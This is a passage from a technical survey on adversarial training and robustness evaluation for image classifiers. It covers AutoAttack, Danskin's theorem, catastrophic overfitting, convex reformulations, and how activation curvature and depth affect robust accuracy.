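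AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, made it harder to overestimate robustness by accident. It combines four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a margin-based loss that doesn't change when all the logits are scaled by the same factor, so it avoids the problem that affected defensive distillation. The third looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

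AutoAttack still misses some adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues ran a more compute-intensive version of it on the 3,200 images that their first round of attacks had left undecided, and it found only 2 more adversarial examples. Square Attack, run for many more steps than usual, found 7, and their branch-and-bound method found 88.

### How researchers test robustness now

Researchers now usually report results for several attacks, often including AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues, for example, used PGD, two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, AutoAttack, and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), an early form of PGD. When a network is small enough, a verifier can determine whether adversarial examples exist for some of the images on which every attack failed.

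Running a standard collection of attacks isn't enough to test a defence if the attacks don't cover part of it. In their main experiment, Bai and colleagues inserted rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the original pixels of each image. Training on these expanded images raised clean accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%. When an attacker could also change the inserted pixels, accuracy fell to zero under all five attacks.

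Bai and colleagues then reset the inserted pixels to their original values after each attack, just before classification. Accuracy rose to 88.11% under PGD and 86.25% under AutoAttack, but only to 60.02% under BIM. Because the attacks didn't account for the reset, they had relied mostly on changes to the inserted pixels, which the reset undid.

The AutoAttack figure is therefore not a reliable measure of this network's robustness, and a simpler attack gave a much lower figure. Bai and colleagues say they wanted to study the shape of the loss and were not claiming an unbeatable defence. To test the reset as a defence, an attacker would have to keep the inserted pixels constant and use the whole budget on the original ones.

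## What non-convexity does to adversarial training

Adversarial training repeats the attacker's search on every batch, with new weights each time. The loss is non-convex in the weights, as in ordinary neural network training, but it is also non-concave in the perturbation, so the trainer can't reliably compute the worst-case loss that training is supposed to reduce.

Each attack gives the trainer a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding errors. Most of the problems described below come from the second cause.

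General theory about min-max problems offers little help with adversarial training. In 2021, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis studied constrained min-max problems with smooth objectives that are neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser. They proved that finding even an approximate local solution is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Their proof uses constraints that link the two players' variables, so it doesn't directly cover adversarial training, where the attacker's budget doesn't depend on the weights. A more basic obstacle is that the attack problem is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient way to evaluate the training objective on every network.

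### Danskin's theorem

Even if the trainer could find the worst perturbation δ exactly, updating the weights would still require the gradient of the maximum loss, and the δ that attains this maximum changes with the weights. Practitioners ignore that dependence by finding δ, holding it fixed, and taking the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights.

Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, says when this is correct. Write the worst-case loss as

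F(θ) = max over δ in S of Φ(θ, δ).

The theorem requires the following:

- The allowed set S is compact (closed and bounded), as the attacker's box and ball are.
- Φ is continuous, and it is differentiable in θ for every δ.
- The gradient of Φ with respect to θ is continuous in θ and δ together.

Then the rate at which F changes as the weights move in a direction d is the largest value of d·∇Φ(θ, δ*) over all the worst perturbations δ*, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If there is only one worst perturbation, F has a gradient, which equals ∇Φ(θ, δ*), so the usual recipe is exact.

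Real training violates these assumptions because ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere in their weights and PGD may not find a worst perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attack is inexact, but that adversarial training still seems to work well.

### When the gradient at a worst perturbation points the wrong way

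Moving against the gradient at a worst perturbation can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate is. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), disproving a corollary that Mądry and colleagues had stated in an appendix. Mądry and colleagues had gone further than the theorem, claiming that the step lowers the worst-case loss at any worst perturbation where the gradient isn't zero.

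*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) gives a short counterexample to the corollary. Let the loss be xδ, where x is the only weight and δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a worst perturbation, so an attacker may return δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to x is 1. A gradient descent step then makes x negative, which increases |x|. This is a slightly unfair test of the corollary, because x = 0 is already the minimum and no direction reduces the worst-case loss.

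Adding a second weight removes that objection. Let the loss be θ₁ + 2θ₂δ, so the worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂|. Training starts at θ = (1, 0), where the worst-case loss is 1. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (0.9, −0.2) and the worst-case loss rises to 1.3, although lowering θ₁ alone would have reduced it.

Danskin's theorem implies that moving along the gradient (1, 2) raises the worst-case loss. The mistake in the corollary is to conclude that moving the opposite way must lower it. That would follow if F were differentiable, but F has a kink at θ₂ = 0, and at a kink a function can increase in both directions. Moving against (1, 2) makes δ = 1 less harmful but δ = −1 more harmful.

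Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary learning rates. If δ = −1 started with a loss 0.01 lower than δ = 1, any learning rate above about 0.0033 would still raise the worst-case loss. Near-ties seem to be common. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that attacks on one image from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. This agrees with the 100,000-start experiment by Mądry and colleagues.

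Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi collects several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). In the two-weight example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers the loss for both perturbations.

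On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, the kind people use, and they say current theory can't explain why. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice.

The two-weight example suggests one reason. After the bad step to (0.9, −0.2), the only worst perturbation is δ = −1, with gradient (1, −2). The next step leads to (0.8, 0), where the worst-case loss is 0.8. Two DDi steps would have reached the same point. The bad step used the wrong gradient and raised the worst-case loss, but the next attack found the perturbation responsible, and training on it corrected the error. Subgradient methods work this way when the loss is convex in the weights: individual steps may increase the loss, but the method still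 converges if the step sizes shrink suitably. For neural networks, this is only a plausible explanation.

The correction depends on small steps. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a version where the attacker and the trainer take turns making the best response to each other's last move. They proved that this may never converge, even for a linear classifier on a simple model of the data, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. The loss xδ is a simple example. If both x and δ must lie between −1 and 1, the trainer answers δ = 1 with x = −1, the attacker answers with δ = −1, the trainer moves to x = 1, and so on forever, without x ever reaching 0.

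### How accurately should the trainer solve the attack?

Wang and colleagues studied how much computation is worth using to make an inexact attack more accurate. They used the stationarity measure described earlier, ε‖∇‖₁ − δ·∇, where ∇ is now the gradient with respect to the input. A value near zero means that the attack has almost reached a stationary point.

They trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and varied the attack used in training. With 20 attack steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks. In those runs the stationarity measure was more concentrated near zero, while the distribution of the training loss looked almost the same in every run. Once the steps were long enough to cross the box, raising their number from 10 to 40 improved robustness little, if at all.

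The timing mattered more. PGD easily found perturbations with a low value of the measure early in training, but this became harder later. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes over the training data), and the final network was more robust, so accurate attacks at the start were apparently harmful. They suspect that very hard examples push a network towards overly complex features before it has learned simple ones.

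Their method, dynamic training, stops attacking each image once the measure falls below a threshold, and lowers that threshold to zero as training proceeds. On the 8-layer network, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 40.0% to 42.4% and clean accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%. On a much wider residual network, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 48.7%, compared with 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under a margin-based attack, however, the two accuracies were closer, at 47.3% and 46.8%, so part of the larger gap under PGD may come from a difference in how well cross-entropy guides PGD on the two networks.

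Wang and colleagues also prove that their method converges, assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation throughout the box. If the loss curves downward by at least μ and the measure is at most c, the perturbation is within √(c/μ) of the unique worst one, so the weight gradient is nearly right too. The final error contains a term proportional to c/μ that more training can't remove. This guarantee doesn't hold when the loss has several local maxima.

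### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM needs one input gradient per update, compared with ten for 10-step PGD. But even if FGSM is good enough for the first 20 epochs, using it for all of them can make accuracy under PGD collapse, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this *catastrophic overfitting* in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

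Cevher's table of CIFAR-10 results shows the collapse. "Best" is the best checkpoint during training and "last" is the final one. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and BETA is a different attack explained below.

| Attack used in training | Clean, last | FGSM, last | 10-step PGD, best | 10-step PGD, last | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.4% | 94.2% | 42.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
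| 10-step PGD | 83.2% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 42.6% |
| 10-step BETA | 85.3% | 51.1% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.1% |

The final FGSM-trained network is more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, so FGSM no longer works as an attack on it. This problem doesn't show up in the training loss, because the trainer measures the loss on those same examples.

One pixel is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that |δ| ≤ 1 and that the negative margin of some image is

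h(δ) = −0.8 + 0.3δ + wδ(1 − δ),

where w ≥ 0 depends on the weights and a positive h means an error. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM always moves to δ = 1. There the last term vanishes and h = −0.5, whatever w is.

| w | h at the FGSM point | True maximum of h | Where it is | Largest error of the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | δ = 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.38 | δ = 0.65 | 1 |
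| 4 | −0.5 | +0.36 (error) | δ ≈ 0.54 | 4 |

Training with FGSM does not penalize a large w on this image. If a larger w helps on other images, w will grow, and the loss will form a peak between the clean image and the FGSM point. At w = 4, PGD started from the clean image with steps of 0.25 would find an error on its first step. The effect is stronger in real networks, where the FGSM point ends up with a lower loss than the clean image.

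This failure requires curvature with respect to the input. FGSM is exact here for w up to 0.3. On a two-class linear model it is always exact, so one-step training can't fail this way.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong, Rice and Kolter found that a small change usually made one-step training work. They started from a random point in the box, took an FGSM step of 1.25ε, and clipped the result back into the box. With a learning-rate schedule that allowed very short training, they trained a CIFAR-10 network in six minutes to 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. An ImageNet network reached 43% at ε = 2/255 in 12 hours. Earlier methods had needed about 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet for the same results. They also recommended checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping training when it drops.

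In the one-pixel example with w = 4, about 29% of random starts now lead to an error, so training at least sometimes includes the peak.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) argues that the random start helps mainly by shortening the final perturbation, rather than by making the attack harder to evade, and that it doesn't prevent the collapse at larger budgets. With a uniform start and a step of 1.25ε, clipping leaves a typical ℓ2 length of about 0.89 times that of plain FGSM. Shorter steps are safer because the linear approximation tends to be more accurate over short distances. In the example, a step of 0.8 from the clean image, with no randomness, lands at h = 0.08, which is an error.

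They also showed that a convolutional network with one layer and a few filters can collapse, so collapse does not require great depth or a huge number of weights. The failures all involved a loss of local linearity, meaning that gradients at nearby points in the box stopped pointing the same way.

Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises this directly. It adds to the training loss a multiple of

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

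where η is a random point in the box and the cosine is 1 when the two gradients have the same direction. In the one-pixel example the cosine is just +1 or −1, depending on whether the slopes agree. The average penalty is zero up to w = 0.3, exactly the range in which FGSM is right, and then grows to 0.35 at w = 1 and 0.46 at w = 4. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, one-step training reached about 48% accuracy under PGD with GradAlign and 45% with random starts, compared with about 50% for training with 10-step PGD. GradAlign also kept one-step training stable at larger budgets, where random starts failed.

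The breakdown of linearity describes the collapse well but doesn't explain what causes it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2023) could trigger catastrophic overfitting at much smaller perturbation budgets by adding artificial features to the training images. These features predicted the label but were too weak to withstand an attack. The researchers concluded that the network curves its loss surface to use such features while still resisting FGSM, which would make the data part of the cause.

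Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) attribute catastrophic overfitting to the combination of an ℓ∞ budget and gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM moves every pixel by ε, including those with almost no gradient. If only 30 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values have a nonzero gradient, all of equal magnitude, the cosine between the FGSM step and the gradient is about 0.1. Nearly all of the step then goes in directions where the linear approximation predicts no change, so it misses any change in the loss that curvature causes there. They propose adjusting the norm used in training according to how concentrated the gradient is. These accounts are compatible, and both still depend on curvature.

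The table also shows a milder problem called robust overfitting, a gap between training and test images that develops gradually and isn't a failure of the attack. Training with 10-step PGD loses about seven points between its best and last checkpoints, while training with BETA hardly shows the problem. BETA runs a separate attack toward each wrong class, raising that class's logit relative to the true class's, and then trains on the most successful result with cross-entropy. The attacker and the trainer thus use different objectives, which is what "non-zero-sum" means in Cevher's title. On CIFAR-10, this requires nine attacks per image instead of one. BETA's advantage is also smaller under APGD, where the last checkpoints differ by only 1.5 points. The PGD-trained network oddly does better under APGD than under plain PGD, so gaps of a few points in this table deserve little weight.

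### Penalising curvature instead of searching

GradAlign still needs an attack, though one that takes little compute. Other methods rely more on the penalty. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved as a function of the input, and they tried to reduce the curvature directly. Their penalty is the squared difference between the input gradients at the image and at a nearby point, in a direction where curvature tends to be high. For the one-pixel example, this penalty is proportional to w².

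In the same year, Qin and colleagues penalised the linear approximation's largest error anywhere in the box, shown in the last column of the one-pixel table. Finding that error is also a non-concave problem, but a few steps were enough. They reported 47% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 under a strong attack.

Penalising curvature makes FGSM, a single-step attack, reliable enough that lowering the loss at the point it finds also lowers the worst-case loss. But this penalty alone doesn't make a network robust, because a linear model has no curvature and can still be very vulnerable. Qin and colleagues therefore also penalise the change in loss that the linear approximation predicts.

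All these methods differentiate the loss with respect to the input. Johnson and Rim (2026) tried to avoid this in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They start from the fact that a ReLU network is a fixed linear function (plus a constant) as long as no unit switches on or off. At each hidden layer, which changes its input z to relu(z), they take the difference relu(z) − z and pass it through the remaining layers without the activation functions to get a vector of logit changes. Training then penalises the network if adding a multiple of that vector to its logits would change the prediction. One epoch on MNIST took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step PGD.

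The next table gives their accuracies under AutoAttack, with the ℓ2 budget as a fraction of the image's own length.

| Relative budget | Ordinary training | No input gradients | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
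| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The method matches PGD training up to a perturbation budget of about 0.02 and then falls behind. Johnson and Rim attribute this to ReLU boundaries. When a perturbation crosses one, a unit switches and the network's matrix changes by a rank-one term, the product of one column and one row. A short perturbation crosses few boundaries, so the description computed at the clean image remains nearly correct. A long one crosses many, and the accumulated changes may make the network respond to quite different directions by the end of the perturbation. PGD can follow these changes because it recomputes its gradient after each step.

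The explanation fits the results, but Johnson and Rim did not count the crossings. The match at small budgets is also weak evidence that the penalty helps, because there was little room for improvement. At 0.02, accuracy is already 98.63% with ordinary training, and the new method correctly classifies 34 more of the 10,000 images. At 0.10, the penalty raises accuracy by 17 points, which is better evidence that it helps, although PGD training does better.

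### Larger budgets and the loss in the weights

So far the budget has mattered because it gives the input more room to curve. It also changes the surface on which the trainer moves. Consider two nearby settings of the weights, θ and θ′, with worst perturbations δ and δ′. If the loss is smooth, the two weight gradients differ by at most

A‖θ − θ′‖ + B‖δ − δ′‖,

where A and B measure how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other. The second may not, because the worst perturbation can jump from one side of the allowed set to the other. With an ℓ2 budget, the jump can be as long as 2ε. The worst-case loss can therefore have kinks in the weights even when the network is perfectly smooth, and a larger budget allows sharper ones.

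A large perturbation budget ε can also shrink the gradient at the start of training. Take a linear classifier with one weight w, inputs x = ±1 and labels equal to the sign of x. At w = 0 the classifier cannot tell the classes apart, and its logistic loss is log 2. For w > 0 the worst-case margin is w(1 − ε), so as w increases from 0 the loss initially falls at a rate of (1 − ε)/2. This rate is 0.5 without an attacker and 0.05 when ε = 0.9. Once ε exceeds 1, the worst-case loss is lowest at w = 0.

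Liu and colleagues reported related effects in neural networks in 2020. Under large budgets, it was harder for training to leave a poor starting point, gradients were more scattered, and training ended in sharper minima. They got better results by varying the budget during training instead of fixing it at full size from the start. These effects may also partly explain why weak attacks help early in training in Wang and colleagues' experiments, since a weak attack acts much like a smaller budget.

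### Very wide networks

Despite all this, PGD training usually does reach a low loss on its own adversarial examples. The best-developed explanation concerns very wide networks. If a network has enough units, its weights hardly need to move from their random starting values θ₀ to fit the data, and over such short distances the output is almost linear in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

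A network that is nearly linear in its weights is still non-linear in its input x, so the attack is just as hard. But for any fixed perturbation, a loss that is convex in the network's output is nearly convex in the weights.

Gao and colleagues used this in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019). They treat the attacker as a source of arbitrary examples. A standard result in online learning is that gradient descent on a sequence of convex losses does almost as well, on average, as the best fixed weights for that sequence, no matter how the losses were chosen. So if some weights near the initial weights are robust, training reaches a low loss against the attack it used, even if that attack keeps stopping at poor local maxima.

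The guarantee covers only the attack used in training. With FGSM, it would ensure only a low loss on FGSM examples, which a catastrophically overfitted network also has. The theorem explains why training rarely gets stuck, but it doesn't establish whether the trained network is robust.

The first version also required a network width exponential in the number of pixels and an unusual activation function. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) reduced the required width to a polynomial and allowed ReLU for two-layer networks, provided the training examples are far enough apart relative to the perturbation budget.

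Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove a stronger kind of convergence for a different problem. Two players each control the weights of a wide two-layer network with smooth activations, and the objective is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's. If the players take gradient steps in turn, they approach the equilibrium exponentially fast with high probability. The required width grows like n³/d for n training examples and d inputs. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, that is around 3 × 10¹¹ units, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

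A second result covers the case where both players choose inputs to fixed random networks. Neither theorem covers adversarial training, which mixes the two cases because one player chooses weights and the other chooses pixels.

### Convex training of two-layer networks

For small networks one can remove the non-convexity in the weights altogether. Pilanci and Ergen showed this for two-layer ReLU networks without an attacker in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020). The idea is to list the ways in which a hidden unit can respond to the training set:

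1. For n training images, record which of them switch a unit on. This gives a pattern of n zeros and ones, and only finitely many patterns are possible.
2. Once the pattern is fixed, the unit's outputs on the training images are linear in its incoming weights, and the condition that the weights really produce the pattern is a set of linear inequalities.
3. Give each pattern two weight vectors of its own, one for units with positive output weights and one for units with negative ones, and train all of them together.

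A convex loss is convex in these vectors. Ordinary weight decay becomes a penalty on the sum of their lengths, which is also convex and leaves most of them at zero. The reformulated problem has the same minimum as the original, provided the original network has enough hidden units, and n + 1 are always sufficient.

The number of patterns makes the computation difficult. For 100 images in general position and units without a constant term, there are 200 patterns with two inputs per image but about 3.8 trillion with ten. In practice one has to sample patterns, so the result is no longer exact.

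An attacker breaks the second step, because perturbing an image may switch a unit on or off. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) added constraints to prevent this. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a unit with incoming weights v has to satisfy v·x ≥ ε‖v‖₁ on every training image x that switches it on, and v·x ≤ −ε‖v‖₁ on all the others. No allowed perturbation of a training image can then switch the unit. The network is therefore linear over the allowed perturbations of each training image, so the dual-norm formula gives the worst-case hinge loss exactly, and the training problem stays convex.

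The result is an upper bound on the true minimum worst-case loss. The method computes the worst-case loss correctly for every network that meets the conditions, so the minimum it finds can't be lower than the true one. But it excludes networks with units that switch inside the box, and one of those may be better. As the budget grows, fewer units meet the conditions, and the bound can become loose.

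Two-layer networks with polynomial activations can be adversarially trained to a global optimum using convex optimisation. If each hidden unit computes a quadratic function az² + bz + c, the network is a quadratic function of its input. Maximising a quadratic over an ℓ2 ball is generally non-concave, but the S-lemma, a classical result, turns it into an equivalent convex condition on a matrix. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) used such a condition to write adversarial training as a semidefinite programme, a convex problem whose unknowns include matrices, and proved that this programme has the same global optimum as the original non-convex problem.

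The exactness depends on the ℓ2 ball, which is a single quadratic constraint. A box has one constraint per pixel, and maximising a quadratic over it is NP-hard, because replacing |xᵢ − xⱼ| with (xᵢ − xⱼ)² in the max-cut network gives the same maximum. Size is also a problem, since each matrix for MNIST has 785 rows and about 308,000 distinct entries. For CIFAR-10, Kuelbs and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of an existing 18-layer residual network. Robust accuracy improved, but the convex problem controls perturbations of the features entering those layers and does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move the features.

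## Which architectures train to be more robust

Exact convex training works only for small or specially built networks. In practice, someone who wants a robust image classifier picks an architecture, trains it on PGD examples and measures the result. Changing the activation function or the arrangement of layers can raise or lower robust accuracy by several percentage points.

An architecture may appear more robust because it gave the attacker or the trainer an easier optimisation problem, but there are other possible explanations. The network may have more capacity, meaning that it can represent more functions, or it may fit the training images less tightly and so do better on new ones. The attack used for testing may also have failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

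Measuring robust accuracy on the training images helps distinguish these explanations. Easier optimisation or extra capacity should raise it, whereas regularisation usually lowers it while test accuracy holds steady or improves.

### Smoothing ReLU on ImageNet

In 2020, Cihang Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth functions in a 50-layer residual network and trained it on ImageNet with a one-step attack. They argued that the sudden change in ReLU's slope gives poor gradients for both the attack and the training.

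To test this without changing the network, they kept ReLU in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, and used the slope of a smooth approximation to ReLU only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. They could make this substitution for the attack, the weight update or both. The table shows accuracy at ε = 4/255.

| Where the smooth function replaces ReLU | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
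|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Backward pass of the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Backward pass of the weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both backward passes | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Everywhere, using SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

A network trained with smooth backward passes is still an ordinary ReLU network, so the gain of 3.9 points must come from some improvement in the training process rather than from extra capacity.

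The 1.5 points from smoothing only the attack fit the optimisation account well, because a better search produces harder training examples. The 2.8 points from smoothing only the weight update are harder to interpret. The smooth slope lets a unit just below its kink keep learning, which would make optimisation easier. But it also makes the loss gradient used in the update slightly wrong, which could act as regularisation.

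Using SiLU everywhere adds another 5.4 points. This changes the network's function as well as its gradients, so the backward-pass experiment can't explain this gain.

An activation that makes the loss less kinked may help mainly by strengthening the weak one-step attack used in training. If so, its advantage should shrink when training uses an attack with more steps.

### Low curvature and robust overfitting

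Singla and colleagues trained with ten steps of PGD and found a much less consistent benefit. They used an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it with 20 steps and five restarts. The activations appear in order of their largest second derivative, with ReLU added for comparison. "Early stopping" refers to the checkpoint that was most robust on a separate validation set.

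| Activation | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| GELU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the SiLU network fits the attacked training images far worse than the ReLU network, with an accuracy of 56% against 82%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if SiLU made training easier. SiLU acts as a regulariser here. It nearly eliminates robust overfitting, since robust accuracy falls by only half a point after the best checkpoint, but it doesn't raise peak robust accuracy.

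Results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, follow the same pattern. At the end of training, SiLU had 24.3% robust accuracy and ReLU had 18.8%. With early stopping, SiLU reached 25.8% and ReLU 25.9%, and SiLU's remaining advantage was about one percentage point of clean accuracy.

Smoothness seems to matter little in these experiments. LiSHT is smooth but overfits more than ReLU. Leaky ReLU has a kink, but with a slope of 0.5 below zero, its gap between training and test robustness was only 4 points, compared with 33 for ordinary ReLU. It too reduced overfitting without improving test accuracy, which was 48.7%.

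Differences of a few tenths of a point in these tables mean little. Singla and colleagues report ReLU's final robust accuracy as 49.25% in one table and 49.47% in another, although the two rows have identical training and clean accuracies.

Regularisation should help some network sizes more than others. In a separate experiment with Wide ResNets, a SiLU network with a width factor of 4 performed as well as a ReLU network with a width factor of 15. At large widths, SiLU and ReLU networks had similar test errors, and the paper concludes that low-curvature activations such as SiLU may not be useful there.

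### The dispute over the best curvature

Singla and colleagues conclude that high activation curvature lowers robustness. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that robustness is best when the activation's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10, far above standard SiLU's 0.5. They tested three families of smooth activation functions, including the adjustable softplus, and in each family robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose with curvature up to this range and fell beyond it.

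The CIFAR-10 comparison used an 18-layer residual network and DAJAT, a form of adversarial training built around data augmentation. The best new activation, whose largest second derivative was 7, reached 54.8% robust accuracy, compared with 51.7% for GELU, 51.4% for ReLU and 48.1% for SiLU.

The two papers' results are more consistent than their conclusions. Both papers tested the function x·sigmoid(αx), which is SiLU when α = 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its largest second derivative is α/2. The next table lists this value alongside Singla and colleagues' results at the end of training.

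| α | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% | 1.8 |
| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 20.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% | 33.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% | 38.6 |

Test accuracy rises in every row and is highest at a second derivative of 5, which is within the range Yu and colleagues recommend. Higher curvature widens the gap between training and test accuracy only because training accuracy rises faster. So the findings are compatible, because low curvature limits overfitting even though moderately high curvature gives better test accuracy.

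The size of the benefit is less settled. Moving from SiLU into the recommended range gained 1.7 points in the older experiments and 6.7 in the newer ones. Data augmentation may account for some of the difference, because a tighter fit does less harm when augmentation already limits overfitting, but neither paper tested this.

Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the limits of 4 and 10 are approximate. The broad trend is more trustworthy than any single run, because neighbouring settings gave similar results and the three families nearly coincided below a second derivative of 15. The trend also appeared with a wider network, with two other training methods and on CIFAR-100.

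Across different kinds of activation, however, the largest second derivative predicts robustness poorly. ELU, which is exponential below zero and linear above it, has a maximum of 1.0 but reached only 43.1%, well below GELU, whose maximum is 0.8. The paper's comparison also gives 0.362 for Mish, which is wrong because the second derivative of Mish at zero is 0.64.

The paper attributes poor results below 4 to limited expressivity, since clean accuracy falls there as well. But a less sharply curved activation doesn't limit what the network can represent, because rescaling the weights can make up for it, as with tanh and sigmoid. For example, a SiLU network can exactly match one with α = 14 (a largest second derivative of 7) if its incoming weights and biases are 14 times as large and its outgoing weights are one-fourteenth as large.

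Training evidently doesn't find those weights. The starting weights, the step size and weight decay all bias it toward some scales over others. The best curvature therefore depends partly on the training set-up, and could be different for a network whose units receive larger or smaller inputs.

### Curvature in the weights

The two papers also measure different kinds of curvature. Singla and colleagues measured how the output bends as the image changes, which directly affects the attacker. Yu and colleagues measured how the training loss bends as the weights change. For a network with one hidden layer, output f, target t and squared loss ½(f − t)², the second derivative with respect to the weight from pixel k to unit j is

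(aⱼσ′(zⱼ)xₖ)² + (f − t)·aⱼσ″(zⱼ)xₖ².

The activation's second derivative appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by the prediction error f − t. It therefore matters most early in training, or on images the network still gets wrong.

For trained networks, they took the root mean square of these second derivatives over all the weights. It was lowest when the activation's second derivative was between 4 and 10, and they concluded that flatter minima explain the better robustness.

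The evidence linking flatness to robustness is indirect, because flatness was measured in networks trained without any attack and robustness in other networks trained with one. The flatness measure also depends on how the weights are scaled. If a network computes the same function with a weight ten times as large, the second derivative with respect to that weight is a hundred times smaller. Since changing α changes the natural scale of the weights, some of the apparent difference in flatness may be unrelated to robustness.

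None of this shows that the attack problem became easier. The recommended activations bend more sharply than SiLU or GELU, which would normally make the attacker's loss more curved. The robustness gain could come from better weight updates, a different effective strength of weight decay, or both.

### Very deep networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that adding layers to an already deep image classifier helps more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They trained ImageNet networks against a 30-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale to push the image towards a random wrong class. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas clean accuracy under ordinary training rose by only 0.5. Robustness kept improving up to 638 layers.

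Xie and Yuille interpret this as underfitting, because attacked images are harder to fit and so require a larger network. The adversarially trained networks' accuracy on clean images also rose by 6.1 points from the shallowest to the deepest. Both results support a capacity explanation, but they don't show that depth in particular is necessary. The deeper networks also have more weights and use more computation, and the experiment didn't include a wider network of the same size for comparison.

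Normalisation had a much larger effect than depth. A 152-layer network trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images reached 20.9% robust accuracy, compared with 39.2% for one trained on attacked images alone. Xie and Yuille traced the lower accuracy to batch normalisation. Clean and attacked images produced different means and variances inside the network, so one stored set fitted neither well.

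Mixed training reached 38.3% with separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images, and 39.0% with group normalisation, which uses only the current image's statistics. The same convolutional filters could evidently serve both kinds of image, so a lack of capacity did not cause the original failure. The failure did not occur with a perturbation budget of ε = 8.

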